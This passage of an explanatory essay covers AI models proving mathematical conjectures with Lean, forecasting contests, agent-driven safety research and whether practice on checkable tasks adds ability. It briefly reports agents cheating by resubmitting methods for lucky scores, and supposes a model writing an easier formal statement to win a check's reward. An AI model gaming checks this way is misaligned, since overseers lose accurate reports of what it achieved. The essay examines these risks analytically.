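OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture for every dimension on 18 October 2026 and had a version that passed Lean's checks the next day, according to InternetUA's *Зламав гіпотезу 1991 року* (2026). The conjecture, which Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991, implies that waves cannot stay extremely concentrated for long. Mathematicians had proved the two-dimensional case in 2019. The models' result also settles the Kakeya conjecture and Stein's restriction conjecture, two other central problems in the same field.

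This meets the first sense of exceeding an approver, since the models produced work that no person had managed to produce. It also shows why a check can be better than an opinion, because a mathematician who disliked the approach could not have lowered its score in Lean.

People still have to decide whether the formal statement means what they intended. The twin prime conjecture is that beyond every number there are two primes that differ by 2. Suppose someone writes this in Lean as "beyond every number there are primes p and q that differ by at most 2", but forgets to require that p and q be different. A proof could then use the same prime for both, and Lean would correctly accept it, even though it doesn't prove the twin prime conjecture.

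noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, an analysis of results that OpenAI published in August 2026, describes this kind of mistake as a theorem that is true but off target. It makes no noise, because the checker has done its job. The risk could grow if a model wrote both the statement and the proof while training rewarded it for passing the check, because a slightly easier statement would earn the same reward. For the August results, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* explains that the model itself put its arguments into Lean.

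Checking the statement is still much less work for a person than checking the proof. The statement may take a few lines, plus the definitions it uses, while the proof can run to thousands of lines. The person's competence limits which question the system answers but has little effect on how hard that question can be.

The volume of results can make even this reading a burden. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examines a collection of proofs that OpenAI released on 6 October. The company had given its model about 4,000 open problems and published results on 372, of which 42% had complete Lean certificates. By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, and nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. According to the collection's notes, some results without a Lean version "could have issues" (*OpenAI Math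 Collection*, 2026).

A valid proof can be a poor explanation. The computer scientist Henry Yuen, in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, complains that the write-up of one of the August results spends a long time on routine set-up, then introduces its main idea deep in the paper without comment. The Lean version did not help him understand the result. Lean can check whether a proof is correct, but a reader has to judge whether it is clear, and this model was much better at writing correct proofs than clear ones.

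### Forecasts and research

Forecasts can be checked against what actually happens. Metaculus, which runs forecasting contests, compared a team of ten professional forecasters with one of the ten best AI systems on questions from May to August 2026. Ben Wilson reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. In spring 2025, the gap had been 20 points. In September 2026, AI systems also took the first two places in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines.

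A single event is a noisy check because a better forecast can score worse. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and the penalty for a forecast is the square of its distance from the outcome. A forecast of 70% has an expected penalty of 0.21, and an overconfident forecast of 90% has 0.25. But if the event happens, the overconfident forecaster gets the lower penalty. It would take about 80 similar questions to clearly distinguish the better forecaster's lead from luck. The main drawback is the wait, which is short for next week's election and long for the climate in 2050.

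Benchmarks can provide a faster check on some kinds of research. Chen and colleagues had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods that would reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery, in small language models. Each agent proposed a method, trained a model for about half an hour, received a score and tried again. The researchers also gave 28 people with experience in AI safety up to eight hours each to suggest ideas. Their ideas covered seven of the ten behaviours, and the best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven.

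The comparison favoured the agents because the people could not test and improve their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 attempts per problem, so some of it was luck. It is better evidence that fast feedback is valuable than that the agents had better ideas. Fast feedback is still a considerable advantage, and since an agent costs about $4 an hour and a researcher $150, a developer could afford many attempts.

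A benchmark is a weaker check than the rules of Go, because a model can improve on the test without improving in the way people care about. Chen and colleagues guarded against this by giving agents three to five benchmarks for each problem and combining the scores with a geometric mean. A method that closed 80% of the gap to a perfect score on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would score zero. The best methods also improved results on a benchmark the agents had not seen. When agents had only one benchmark, their improvements did not carry over.

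The agents cheated in about 2.4% of their attempts, mostly by submitting the same method repeatedly to get a lucky score. The researchers limit their conclusions to problems that people can measure, and note that some failures may have no benchmark because nobody has noticed them yet.

### Whether practice on checkable answers adds ability

AlphaGo Zero began without any information about good play, so everything it learned about Go came from practice. A language model is trained on an enormous amount of human work before it starts practising mathematics or programming. The practice might teach it something new, or might only make it more reliable at using what it learned from that work.

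Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They compared base models, which had only learned to predict text, with versions that had also practised on problems with checkable answers. They gave each model k attempts at a problem and counted it as solved if any attempt was right. If a model has probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of success is

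pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them when given many attempts, often more than a hundred. The researchers concluded that practice mostly made models better at finding solutions they could already produce, and that it narrowed the range of solutions they tried.

An invented example shows how both results can be true. Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each of ten problems. After training, it has a 90% chance of solving eight of them and no chance of solving the other two. Its average success rate on the first attempt rises from 5% to 72%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model would almost certainly solve all ten, while the trained model would solve only eight.

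AlphaGo's designers had seen a similar pattern in 2016. The self-play network played better than the imitation network but was less useful for guiding the search. Silver and colleagues suggest this is because people consider a variety of promising moves, while training on results concentrates on the single best one.

Later studies disputed the conclusion about language models. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argued that base models given many attempts sometimes reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. This is easy when the answer is a whole number below 1,000. When the researchers also required correct reasoning, the trained model kept its lead over the base model even with many attempts.

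In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a small model for much longer and on a wider range of tasks. The trained model learned to solve some problems that the starting model had failed on every attempt. The gains were largest where the starting model was weakest, and on some mathematics tests the range of problems the model could solve hardly grew or even shrank. The amount and variety of training seem to matter, which may explain part of the disagreement.

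The distinction between adding an ability and drawing it out also becomes less useful as k grows. AlphaGo Zero's first network gave some probability to every legal move, so in principle it could have played a perfect game before any training. But with about 250 choices at each of 150 moves, its chance of producing any particular game at random was about 1 in 10³⁶⁰, and nobody would say that it already knew how to play and that training drew this out.

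For a language model, the practical question is how many attempts the base model would have needed to solve a problem. Training has made the model more reliable if the base model would have succeeded once in 200 attempts, but has in practice given it a new ability if the base model would have needed a trillion. Most of the experiments in this dispute used small models and a few hundred or a few thousand attempts. We can't learn from them how often a base model would have found a proof of the local smoothing conjecture by chance, though it is hard to believe that a few thousand attempts would have been enough.

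### Tasks without a check

Many important tasks have no equivalent of a winning position or a valid proof. A historian's interpretation, a company's strategy and a plan for a research programme all depend on judgements that may never be clearly tested. Training on these tasks usually has to rely on human approval or an AI grader, and both have problems.

Recent assessments agree that AI is doing better on tasks with checkable answers. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reported time horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers. It also found that models were improving on tasks that are hard to score.

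In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, researchers who study AI's effects on society, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. They argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability.

Both descriptions can be right. If a model's score rises from 40 to 90 on checkable work and from 30 to 50 on open-ended work, the model has improved at both, and the gap has grown from 10 points to 40. The improvement on open-ended work could come from skills learned through checkable practice, from better training on approval, or from larger models and more text. METR's findings do not separate these causes.

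Measurement may also explain part of the gap. A correct answer that surprises people gets full credit on a test with an answer key, but may get none from human graders. A model that had become better than its graders at strategy could therefore look as if it had stopped improving. A model could also look better than it is if it had learned to write more persuasively.

### Testing whether the skill transfers

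AlphaZero used the same learning method for chess, shogi and Go, but it trained a separate network for each game, and the one trained on Go could not play chess. A language model uses one network for proofs, programs and business plans, so there is more reason to expect practice at one to help with another. Habits such as checking each step, noticing contradictions and abandoning a bad approach could be useful in almost any task.

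To find out, researchers could make two copies of one base model. They would train one on mathematics and programming with external checks, and the other for just as long on ordinary text about the same subjects. They would train neither copy on approval. They would then give both copies tasks that look open-ended at the time but have a result later, such as proposing changes to a school's timetable, predicting which of several unpublished experiments will succeed, or recommending repairs to an old bridge.

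The kinds of work should vary in how much they resemble mathematics and programming. If the copy that practised on checkable tasks did better at analysing experiments but no better at timetables, its skill would have transferred only to work similar to what it practised. If it did better at everything, the case for broad transfer would be strong. The researchers could repeat the training with more varied checkable tasks, since variety helped Chen's agents find methods that carried over to new tests.

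Human experts should also rate both copies' proposals before the results arrive. If the experts prefer the practised copy's timetables but schools using them run no better, the practice made the model more convincing without making it better at timetables. If they prefer the other copy's timetables but the practised copy's work better, the skill transferred and the experts missed it. Training on their approval could then destroy some of what the model had learned.

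Some questions, such as whether a proposed law is fair, never produce a result to check an answer against. Researchers could ask people to spend several weeks on such a question and see which copy's first answer came closer to their final view. That could show that practice with checkable results helps a system predict considered human judgement, but not that the system had surpassed that judgement.
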